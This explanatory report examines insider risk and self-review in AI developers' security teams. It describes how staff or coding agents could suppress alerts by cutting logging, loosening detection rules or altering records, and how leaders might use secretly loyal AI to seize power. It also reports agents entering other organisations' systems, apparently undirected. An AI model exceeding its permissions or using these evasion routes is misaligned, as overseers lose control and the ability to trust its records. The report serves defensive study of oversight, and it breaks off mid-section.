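# Insider risk and self-review in AI developers' safety and security teams

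## Who handles safety and security alerts at an AI developer?

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, monitor their staff, their customers and the models themselves. This monitoring produces alerts, which are records, made by software or a person, that some activity may breach a safety or security rule and needs a decision. Employees make most of these decisions, and an alert can concern the employee who reads it, a colleague or the company itself. Such cases are examples of self-review, in which a person, team, company or AI model judges its own conduct or work.

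An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems or information, including every employee and contractor. Insider risk is the chance that an insider will cause harm with that access, deliberately or carelessly. The American government definition quoted by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* likewise covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, use "insider" more narrowly, for someone who betrays trust. They note that Britain's authority for personnel security had a similar definition until 2023, when it widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. Under the wide definition, the word does not imply wrongdoing, and it applies to the investigator who opens a case file as well as the engineer named in it.

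### The teams that raise and judge alerts

Corporate security protects the company's networks, devices and offices, and above all its model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it meets Californian and European AI law, lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights.

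Insider-risk staff look at people who already have legitimate access. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes a December 2025 statement in which OpenAI listed an insider-risk programme among its defences. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* described a job advertisement in early 2024 that gives a clearer picture of the daily work. The investigator would combine data from several sources to spot possible threats, conduct discreet inquiries with the legal and human resources departments, and train other staff.

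Another group looks for customers who use the company's models for fraud, hacking or more serious abuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents such cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives each set of abusers a code name. Although these teams investigate customers, their findings also concern their own employer, because a customer who succeeded in misusing a model got past safeguards that colleagues built.

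Alignment researchers study whether models do what their developers intended. Their work now includes routine monitoring of the models that employees use, which produces alerts about suspected misbehavior by the models themselves.

The staff who approve releases mostly judge warnings that others raise, such as a test result suggesting that a model could help someone build a weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

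### One alert, from event to record

Suppose a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software for an engineer, copies the weights of an unreleased model to a storage area outside the approved zone. Companies divide the work differently, but an alert like this passes through six steps: event, log, detection, triage, investigation, and decision and record.

The event is the copying itself. The engineer can see it if she is watching her screen, and she or the people who run the storage system can stop it or delete the copy. Nobody else knows yet that anything has happened.

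The storage system then logs the account, the file, the destination and the time, and the agent's software saves a transcript of the session. Security staff can usually read both. The engineers who administer the logging can also choose which actions are logged and how long the entries are kept. They may also be able to edit or delete entries without leaving a trace, unless the company keeps a tamper-evident log.

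The line triggers an alert because a security engineer has written a detection rule that flags any transfer of weights out of the zone. Whoever maintains the rule can see what it catches and can also change it, by raising a threshold or adding an account to a list of exceptions. Besides alerts from software, OpenAI's framework mentions reports from employees, feedback from users, and notices from regulators or the press.

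Triage is the first decision on an alert, which is whether to close it, investigate it or escalate it to someone with more authority or more independence. Under OpenAI's incident plan, staff assess at this stage whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. An analyst on the night shift finds the alert in his queue with little more than an account name and a file path. He can set its severity, assign it to someone or close it with a line of explanation, and his team leader can see what he did and reverse it. He escalates the alert because he cannot tell whether the engineer ordered the copy, the agent made a mistake or the agent acted against its instructions.

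Fewer people can see the case during the investigation. They might include an insider-risk investigator, a lawyer, someone from human resources and an alignment researcher who can interpret the agent's transcript. The engineer probably cannot see it. OpenAI says this stage is meant to establish the root cause, scope and impact of the incident. That leaves the investigator much discretion over which records to collect, whom to interview and what to put in the file.

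Finally, the head of security talks to the lawyers and the engineer's manager, then decides whether to do nothing, narrow the agent's permissions, withdraw the engineer's access or recommend her dismissal. Somebody records the outcome and the reasons, and anyone who reviews the case later will depend heavily on that record. Staff also have to work out whether the law requires the company to report the incident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline under California's frontier AI statute as 15 days for a critical safety incident, and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A regulator learns of the copied weights through this process only if nobody dismissed the alert at an earlier step and someone at the end judged it reportable.

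### The self-review threat

The analyst reviewing this alert may be the person who, a month earlier, approved the exception that gave the engineer's agents access to the weights. Even if nobody has bribed him and he has nothing to hide, he would be judging the consequences of his own decision.

Auditors call his position a self-review threat. The *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), defines this as the danger that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate" an earlier judgement or piece of work on which the present judgement relies. The earlier work may be the accountant's own or that of anyone else in the same firm or employing organisation. The handbook lists four other threats to professional judgement: self-interest (a financial or other stake in the outcome), advocacy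 (pushing an employer's or client's case too far), familiarity (sympathy that grows from a long or close relationship) and intimidation (real or perceived pressure).

"Threat" here describes the situation and does not accuse the person in it. The code states that bias may be conscious or unconscious, and several of the biases it lists fit the analyst well. He may anchor on his first explanation, that this was an ordinary backup. He may give more weight to signs that his exception was sound than to signs that it was not. If an automated tool has already scored the alert as low risk, he may favour the score over what he can see for himself. He would have passed a background check, and a log of his actions that night would show nothing improper. A dishonest reviewer in his position would have the same opportunity and also a motive, which is why the code treats self-interest as a separate threat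 that can arise alongside self-review.

Good faith is therefore not enough to meet the code's test, which is whether a reasonable and informed third party, weighing the facts available at the time, would probably reach the same conclusion. The code also requires outside auditors to have independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead an informed outsider to conclude that judgement had suffered. The analyst might have independence of mind, but he plainly lacks independence in appearance.

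These rules were written by and for accountants and do not bind a security analyst at an AI company. The analogy is also too broad if applied strictly, because the definition covers colleagues' work and almost every internal reviewer relies on something a colleague did. The code requires an accountant to reduce a threat to an acceptable level, without necessarily eliminating it, by removing the circumstance that creates it, applying safeguards, or declining the work. Handing the alert to another analyst removes the personal connection, though both analysts still work for the company whose controls are in question.

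### What is particular to AI developers

Banks and hospitals also have staff who review their colleagues, but AI developers differ partly in what their staff can access. Delaney and colleagues note that companies generally use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks before announcing the model in April 2026. Outsiders see little of what happens in that period. Staff may also work with helpful-only models, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. An insider with bad intentions could therefore misuse a powerful model or try to steal it.

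Developers often weaken safeguards for legitimate reasons, which makes alerts harder to interpret. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test that involved an unreleased prototype with reduced refusals. The testers left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests in the public product so they could measure the models' maximum capabilities. Access to models without these classifiers can extend well beyond a few researchers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors used Anthropic's models without the blocking classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. An analyst who sees an employee asking a model about pathogens has to work out whether the question was part of that person's job.

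Some of the people who monitor an AI developer's systems are also among those being monitored. At OpenAI, product development executive Thibault Sottiaux recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems, and in August 2026 he moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. There is a good case for the move, because engineers who built a system tend to know where it is weak, but it probably also means that some of them are now checking systems that they or their recent teammates wrote. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting, adds that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change.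 OpenAI replied that it checks its internal tools periodically and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. Both articles appear to rely on the same five unnamed people, so together they are one piece of evidence about one company.

Overlap can also be deliberate and open. For its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked both an internal Stress-Testing Team and METR, an outside evaluation group, to review its account of the dangers its models pose. The internal team read the text that Anthropic withheld from the public, but it was still reviewing its own employer's work.

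AI agents now write and run code with access that only engineers once had, and other models check what they did. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a model that reads the agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. Companies have little choice but to use AI for this because there are so many records. After its agents entered other organisations' systems in a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI had AI systems searching about 50 petabytes of data, which Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing 'sensitive' safety data* estimates would take people millennia. Employees can still weaken the checks by accident. In August 2026, Anthropic was building controls to stop staff from unintentionally running agents with weaker safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

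Martin and Mercer argue that their definition of an insider works for AI if "entity" replaces "person", because a company trusts an agent with access to things it values and the agent can use that access to do harm. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion from American government definitions, which require authorised access and a harmful act but not malicious intent.

The term "insider threat" does not yet have a settled meaning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts sabotage by models as an insider threat, while Delaney and colleagues, who quote that provision, distinguish human insiders from misbehaving models. They advise companies to report on the two separately and to send the part about human insiders to regulators in confidence, because details of the company's defences against them could help a malicious insider. They also ask for different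 evidence, with background checks and past security violations for a person, and behavioural tests and analysis of the model's internal workings for an agent. In the example of the copied weights, the investigator needs both the engineer's records and her agent's transcript until someone establishes which of them began the transfer.

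## How can an insider misuse or suppress an alert?

Several people handle an alert like the one about the copied weights, and someone can interfere with it at each step. The step determines what evidence survives. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert leaves a record of it with his name and the time, but if someone keeps the event out of the logs, there is no alert to review.

### Suppression at each step

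If nobody records the activity, it never triggers an alert, so reading alerts cannot uncover it. The agent might have run on a system that the company never connected to its logging, or an administrator might have switched the logging off. A reviewer can still notice a mismatch between independent records, such as a large bill for computing time on a night when the account's activity log is empty. Most gaps in logging are accidents, so the reviewer would also want to know who could have created this one and whether it ended when the sensitive work did.

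Even when the log is complete, the detector may still miss a suspicious entry because someone has loosened the detection rule. Security teams routinely loosen rules for good reason, since analysts can miss a suspicious transfer among hundreds of daily alerts about harmless backups. An improper change looks much the same, but signs of one may include a vague justification, no end date, an author who benefits from the change, or a sharp fall in alerts about one group while its activity stays level.

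An analyst can close a genuine alert as a false alarm. The closing note stays on record, often with a list of the files the analyst opened before deciding. A reviewer should worry if the note does not fit the evidence, if the analyst closed the case without opening the transcript, or if the same analyst keeps closing alerts about the same person. A single bad closure proves little, because tired analysts make honest mistakes.

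Downgrading or delaying an alert can have much the same effect as dismissing it, and is harder to criticise because there is no dismissal to question. The case sits at low severity, moves from queue to queue or waits for a travelling manager. Meanwhile, the logs may expire and the release may go ahead. Company figures on dismissed alerts will not include the case, so a reviewer has to compare its progress with that of similar alerts and ask what happened during the delay.

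Someone can also send the alert to a friendly reviewer. The head of a research group might suggest that a case about his engineer go to an investigator who used to work for him, giving the reasonable justification that she understands the system. Every later step may still follow the rules. The signs are a case assigned outside the usual rota, a reviewer with ties to the subject, and the same pairing in case after case. The investigator may be honest, and the accountants' code counts familiarity as a threat even when the two people have no agreement.

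After the decision, someone can change the record by rewriting the reasons, backdating an approval or deleting the transcript. Copies of the file then differ, or an approval turns out to have been created after the event it supposedly authorised. Even a tamper-evident log does not help if the analyst's original entry was false, because it preserves false and true entries alike.

### Abuses that use alerts

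An insider can also do harm with alerts that work as intended. Monitoring staff may be able to read colleagues' prompts and file histories, and one of them might look up a former partner or a rival for promotion. That leaves a record of a search unconnected to any open case. Warning a suspect can leave almost no evidence, because it may take only a brief conversation. A reviewer might see that the suspect began deleting files a day after three people opened a restricted case. Similarly, if someone leaks a file, an access log can identify the people who read it, but it cannot show which of them passed it on, or whether that person wanted money or believed the company was hiding a danger.

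Insiders can enforce a rule selectively without writing anything false. Suppose thirty researchers have moved test data to unapproved storage, and the company investigates only the one who criticised its last release. The alert about her is genuine, the investigator's file is accurate and the penalty follows the written policy. A reviewer who checks only her file will approve it, because the evidence of abuse is that the company didn't investigate the other twenty-nine.

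### Motives and levels

Delaney and colleagues write that an insider might turn against a company for reasons including personal grievance, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary. These motives fit people who set out to steal or misuse a model, but people also suppress alerts for more ordinary reasons.

In crime and espionage, suppression is part of the plan and may begin long before any alert exists. Fear of blame usually begins with the alert, when the analyst who approved last month's exception hopes the problem is small and looks for reasons to think so. A manager under commercial pressure may have nothing personal to hide and may sincerely believe that a minor alert should not hold up a release. An analyst acting out of loyalty thinks his colleague was careless and wants to spare her an investigation.

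Individuals, teams and leaders can suppress alerts in different ways. An individual usually has to break or bend a rule. A team can drift into suppression together, for example when its detector has failed and members get used to calling the failures false alarms. Leaders can change the rules by redefining what counts as an incident or exempting executives' accounts from monitoring. They can also cut the budget for logging, and the records will show proper approval for all of these decisions. Leaders can also create pressure to suppress an alert without ordering it. If a manager asks every morning whether an alert is still open, someone may eventually close it in response.

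A control designed for one of these situations can therefore miss another. A background check might find an applicant's undisclosed ties to a foreign government, though Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are hard to catch even with excellent vetting. The same check won't flag an analyst who first becomes frightened years after joining. Separation of duties can stop a lone thief but may fail when both approvers are working to the same deadline. Rechecking a sample of closed alerts will turn up wrongful closures but miss activity that was never logged. Moving the case to another team addresses personal loyalty but does much less to reduce commercial pressure.

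### An analyst finds her own name in the queue

An analyst on the team that monitors employees' use of internal models might spend an evening asking a helpful-only model a long series of questions about malicious software. The monitoring system would send an alert to her team's shared queue, and she would see her own account name there when she was on shift the next morning.

Suppose an honest analyst triggers an alert while testing a new detection rule. She leaves the alert at its original severity, tells someone outside the team that it concerns her, and says where to find the test plan, which was written before the session that triggered the alert. The case history then shows that she viewed the alert, reported it a few minutes later and took no part in the decision. Another honest analyst might close the alert herself with a true explanation, because she knows the activity was harmless.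 Her conclusion would be right, but she would have judged her own case, and the next reviewer would have only her explanation to rely on.

Now suppose she used the model for a private project, which broke a rule but harmed nobody, and she is afraid of losing her access or her job. She may lower the alert's severity to delay the review over the weekend, close the alert as "testing", or ask a friend on the team to close it for her. Later she may write a test plan to justify the session. These actions leave a conspicuous trail: a severity change made by the person under review, a message to a colleague, and a plan dated after the session. If the friend agrees to help, a second member of the team is involved in suppressing the alert.

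Suppose instead that she is malicious and has been gathering material for an outside buyer. She knows how the monitoring works, so she probably tried to avoid an alert. If one appears anyway, her safest course may be to copy the honest analyst by reporting it promptly, staying out of the review and offering a test plan she prepared in advance. The alert's history could then look perfect, and evidence would more likely be found in an exception she requested weeks earlier, a gap in the logs, or questions to the model that the test did not require.

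An investigator who looked only at how each woman handled the alert would suspect the frightened one most and might clear the malicious one. To tell them apart, the investigator has to examine the session and find out whether anyone else knew of the test beforehand.

### What an unrestricted model adds

If the analyst is malicious, the model she used matters as much as the alert. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) describes an insider who gets a model to send its own weights to a foreign government, or who removes its safety filters and has it organise a massive cyberattack. The second scenario is more plausible after the OpenAI cybersecurity test mentioned earlier, in which the models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently without being directed there. The break-in is evidence of what such models can do, though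 it doesn't show how many employees would misuse them.

The added danger depends on how much more capable the internal model is than those already on sale. Delaney and colleagues accept that a developer's safety case is stronger if experiments show that its internal model gives negligible extra help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They also quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic conceded that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

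### When leaders control both the models and the monitoring

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that very advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, and that the leaders of AI projects are among the most likely to try. The paper identifies three things that would make this easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. And they could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

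The argument about exclusive access is the most relevant to alerts. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict who may use them. Forethought expects that these restrictions may not apply to chief executives, who could demand full, unmonitored access by arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. Employees would find this hard to prevent. As AI takes over research, fewer employees would remain to see what the executives were doing, and the executives could hide how capable their models had become.

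An executive who wants to bury an alert now usually needs an analyst to close it or an engineer to change a rule, and either might refuse. Forethought says people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, but does not analyse alert handling. Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, likewise worries that "AI employees" would "never push back against unethical requests". If the systems that review alerts obeyed only the executive, that check would disappear.

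Nobody has good evidence about how likely this is. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) gives the team's guess of a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI systems do not themselves take over. The scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that nobody else can reliably check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. The team acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions. It also says it draws heavily on Forethought's work, so its estimate is not independent support for that work.

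Forethought says that the danger requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and that the risks from loyal and secretly loyal systems also require governments or armies to deploy them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the fullest list of reasons for doubt, although its author, Rose Hadshar, also co-wrote the Forethought report. One is that capabilities such as persuasion and automated research may stop improving at a low level, in which case no developer would gain a lasting lead. Another is that voters, journalists and governments would resist losing power, as long as they could tell what was happening. A company that suppresses its own alerts makes that resistance less likely. Transformer found that American state laws set no minimum standard for safety practices around internal models, and that California has a single science adviser review companies' private risk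 reports.

Other critics doubt that control of a powerful model would give someone political power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project scenario argued that TikTok could never have installed a pro-Beijing candidate by adjusting its algorithm, and that the losers would notice any large shift. The commenter became much less sceptical on learning that the scenario assumed "wildly superhuman" political skill, so the dispute is largely about how capable the models become. A would-be dictator also has reason to hesitate, because, as AI Futures Project points out, a loyal AI and one that intends to betray him later would look basically identical from outside. But this would deter only a leader who doubts his models, and Forethought notes that people might attempt a coup with systems they wrongly believe to be loyal.

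Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that some, such as government oversight, are beyond one person's reach and that others may stop a tempting opportunity from arising. Some readers of *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong summary of Forethought's report, were less confident. One warned that politicians might respond by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies, and 80,000 Hours agrees that more government oversight could make it easier for officials to seize power. Another reader was as worried about outside hackers, who could impersonate a trusted leader. A third asked why companies train helpful-only models at all. Someone replied that it was plausible that companies could do most internal work with models that still refuse harmful requests, fine-tune special versions for particular tests and delete the weights afterwards. This would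 leave insiders with less to misuse.

A company could exempt its executives from monitoring today, so part of the argument does not depend on future AI. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post by a newcomer to the subject, also treats control of access as the nearer danger, because a few private companies already decide who may use the strongest models. Outsiders know little about how companies make those decisions. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026) want developers to report roughly how many employees can use such models, how senior they are and what monitoring is in place. Their list of example disclosures does not include whether any of those employees are exempt from the monitoring.

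## Has this happened, at AI companies or elsewhere?

No public case shows a member of an AI developer's safety or security team suppressing an alert about their own conduct. Other insiders at AI companies have sabotaged training runs, stolen files and changed a chatbot's instructions without permission. The clearest examples of people who influenced inquiries into themselves come from other fields, where courts and official investigators have had years to work out what happened.

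### Sabotage of model training

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of AI models. ByteDance said he tampered with code in June and July because he was frustrated with how his team allocated resources (Xu 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). It denied online rumours that he had disrupted 8,000 processors and cost it tens of millions of dollars, calling those figures "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

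Tian admits only to interfering with one other intern's jobs. In a podcast in October 2026, he said that this intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and that their team leader had done nothing about it. By his account, he responded by having GPT write a program that stopped or froze the intern's jobs, and he used it about five times in ten days. He said he had never touched anyone else's experiments.

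Five former colleagues published a different account, under their own names, on the day the podcast came out. They say the sabotage began in March 2024 and went on until someone caught Tian in the act on 30 July. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute, describes files they say they found in his personal directory. One reversed the direction of learning, so that a model's errors grew instead of shrinking. Another doubled the size of each training step while the logs kept showing normal values. They also accuse him of tying the order of the training data to the clock, so engineers could not replay a failed run to find the cause. If they are right, he prevented alerts by falsifying the measurements that would have triggered them.

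The colleagues are probably who they say they are. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked up three of them and found that two were joint first authors of Goku, a video-generation project that Tian allegedly attacked. Their account may still be inaccurate. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) relies heavily on it but warns that each side is giving its own version. Tian had not replied to the technical allegations when that article appeared.

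Some reports say that the intern joined his colleagues' attempts to find the fault. Rogelberg traced this claim to social media posts in October 2024, which alleged that the intern had sat in meetings about the damage "pretending to be clueless". People Matters attributed a similar claim to an internal ByteDance investigation, but relied only on other media reports for it. The company statements that Xu and Rogelberg reported do not include it. The story is plausible, because an intern would ordinarily attend his team's meetings and could have learned there which explanations his colleagues were considering. But nobody has established that he attended to mislead them.

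Tian had less influence over the formal inquiry. He says ByteDance withdrew his access soon after it caught him, and that he could no longer open even the office messaging app (杨, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, 2026). An unnamed company source said he repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation (Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan. A Beijing court found that he had broken his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit his wages. ByteDance has appealed. The breach-of-contract finding does not establish when the sabotage began or what he did in meetings.

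Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes another Beijing case as the city's first prosecution for sabotaging an AI model. The court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his employer just over 204,000 yuan. He had worked in the company's AI short-drama department, so his employer was an ordinary business that used AI, not a leading developer.

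### Unreviewed changes to Grok

The two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before it answers a user. Neither incident has led to a court case, and most of what is known about them comes from the company.

In February 2025, users got Grok to display its instructions and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who then led its engineering, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

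Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt that Grok used to reply to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the change had violated its policies and circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

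Outsiders noticed both changes because the results appeared in public, and they noticed the May change within hours. They would not see the results if an employee loosened the instructions of a model used only inside the company. xAI also had a stake in its own findings, because the February instruction protected its owner from criticism. Its explanation that one newcomer acted alone may well be true, but it released no change log or review record that would let anyone check. It also did not name the person responsible for the May change, so outsiders cannot tell whether that person had any influence over the inquiry.

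### Theft and eavesdropping

According to The Indian Express, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing AI secrets in a January 2026 verdict. He was accused of taking thousands of pages of confidential material on behalf of China. The Justice Department had charged him in 2024.

ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported the prosecutors' original account. Ding copied files into a note-taking app and converted them to PDFs before uploading them to his own cloud account, which made the uploads harder for Google to spot. He uploaded more than 500 files over about a year. Google noticed some of the uploads in December 2023 and sent an internal investigator to question him. He said that he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. That week, prosecutors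 alleged, he had a colleague scan his badge three times so that he would appear to be in the building. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned, and Google soon learned that he had pitched his own company at an investor conference. The verdict does not prove every detail of this account, but if it is right, Ding influenced the inquiry only by lying to the investigator and faking his attendance record.

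Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting oral communications, and his case has not reached trial. He is a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined the company in July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment of 27 October 2026 does not charge him with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage.

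According to prosecutors, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators believe it had been there since about 28 September. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan nearby, according to L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The room had a camera by early October, and on 5 October it allegedly filmed him looking behind the television. A search of his bag that day turned up a similar device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

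Prosecutors later said in a 23 November court filing that his personal computer contained dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. He had allegedly sorted them by date and renamed them by subject. If the filing is correct, he had been recording for weeks, rather than two days, before anyone found the device behind the television.

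ACS's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* quotes OpenAI's statement that its models helped it understand the device and where it came from, and so identify the employee. The publicly described evidence also includes camera footage and a long record of searches, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed. OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

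Some of those searches might have been an earlier warning. Prosecutors say that Alfozan asked an internal tool where the leadership met, and The Indian Express adds that he looked for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and who would meet Saudi ministers. Someone using his wife's account allegedly asked a chatbot how to build and hide a recorder. It is not publicly known whether any of this raised an alert at the time. An honest analyst could easily have closed any alert about the meeting-room questions, because employees often need to find a meeting room.

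It is disputed whether Alfozan was working for anyone. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. His lawyers deny that he has special or covert ties to the government, and he denies stealing trade secrets for the country. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft, though one of them told a hearing on 24 November that Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives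 3 December as the hearing date for that request.

No public information suggests that Alfozan took part in the investigation. If prosecutors are right about 5 October, he went back to the television five days after security staff took an interest in it, which suggests that nobody had warned him.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. The five unnamed sources for a Reuters report in The Indian Express said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, has since written that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

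Their main complaint was that too many employees could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could study sensitive projects unrelated to their own job. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged spies, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and showed it to some board members after an outside hacker had taken details about GPT-4.

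OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. It points to its separate systems for sensitive projects, and says that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company and that the main repository contains no model weights. A spokeswoman said that the company's recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". One of the five people confirmed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work since the complaints.

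Tighter control of code would not have kept a hidden microphone out of a meeting room, so the microphone does not prove the critics right about code repositories. But their account describes a larger conflict of interest than the analyst's. The executives who received the warnings had set the priorities being criticised, and tighter security might have slowed the work they would be judged on. Without seeing the messages and replies, outsiders cannot tell whether the executives weighed the warnings fairly and disagreed, or gave them too little attention.

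### Insiders who worked on their own cases

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counter-intelligence agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then for Russia, with long breaks, between 1979 and 2001. In the late 1980s his superiors assigned him to a study of past claims that Soviet intelligence had recruited someone inside the bureau. He was examining evidence that might lead to him, and in 1988 he passed the study to the KGB. Years later he searched the FBI's case system for his own name and for the places where he left documents for the Russians, to find out whether his colleagues suspected him. The system recorded those searches, but investigators used the records only after identifying him by other means.

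In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's failure to catch Hanssen despite several warnings. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, and the supervisor did not pursue it. A few years later Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer and said he had wanted to demonstrate a weakness in its security. His superiors believed him. An analyst could similarly claim to have been testing a detection rule, and the excuse would be plausible because it is often true.

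The FBI also spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer because its investigators wrongly believed that the spy worked at the CIA. They identified Hanssen after the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's file on its source. The material included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints. Agents arrested him in February 2001, and he pleaded guilty to 15 counts that July.

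Nickolas Sharp's case is closer to the work of an AI company, because he was a senior developer with administrator access to his employer's cloud systems. The employer was Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment, though prosecutors did not name it. In December 2020, Sharp downloaded gigabytes of the company's confidential data through a service that disguised his internet address. He also cut the retention period for some of its logs to one day, so that much of the evidence would soon disappear.

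Colleagues discovered the intrusion within weeks, and the company put Sharp on the team repairing the damage. While on that team, he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. Ubiquiti did not pay. A brief failure of his home internet connection during the theft gave him away by exposing his real IP address in a surviving log. The FBI searched his home in March 2021, about three months after the theft. He then posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that the company was concealing the seriousness of an outside attack. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20 per cent. Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023, and a federal judge in New York sentenced him to six years in prison, rejecting his claim that he had been running an unauthorised security exercise.

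Ubiquiti's decision to involve him was understandable. Few people knew the affected systems as well as he did, and the team seemed at first to be looking for an outside hacker. An AI developer investigating a stolen checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from partway through training) would probably also want help from the engineers who manage the storage.

### Traders who explained away their own alerts

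Nick Leeson traded futures in Singapore for Barings, a British merchant bank, and also ran the department that should have caught his misconduct. Its staff confirmed the trades, arranged payment and kept the accounts. From 1992 he hid losses in an error account numbered 88888, and he had the account left out of most of the reports sent to London.

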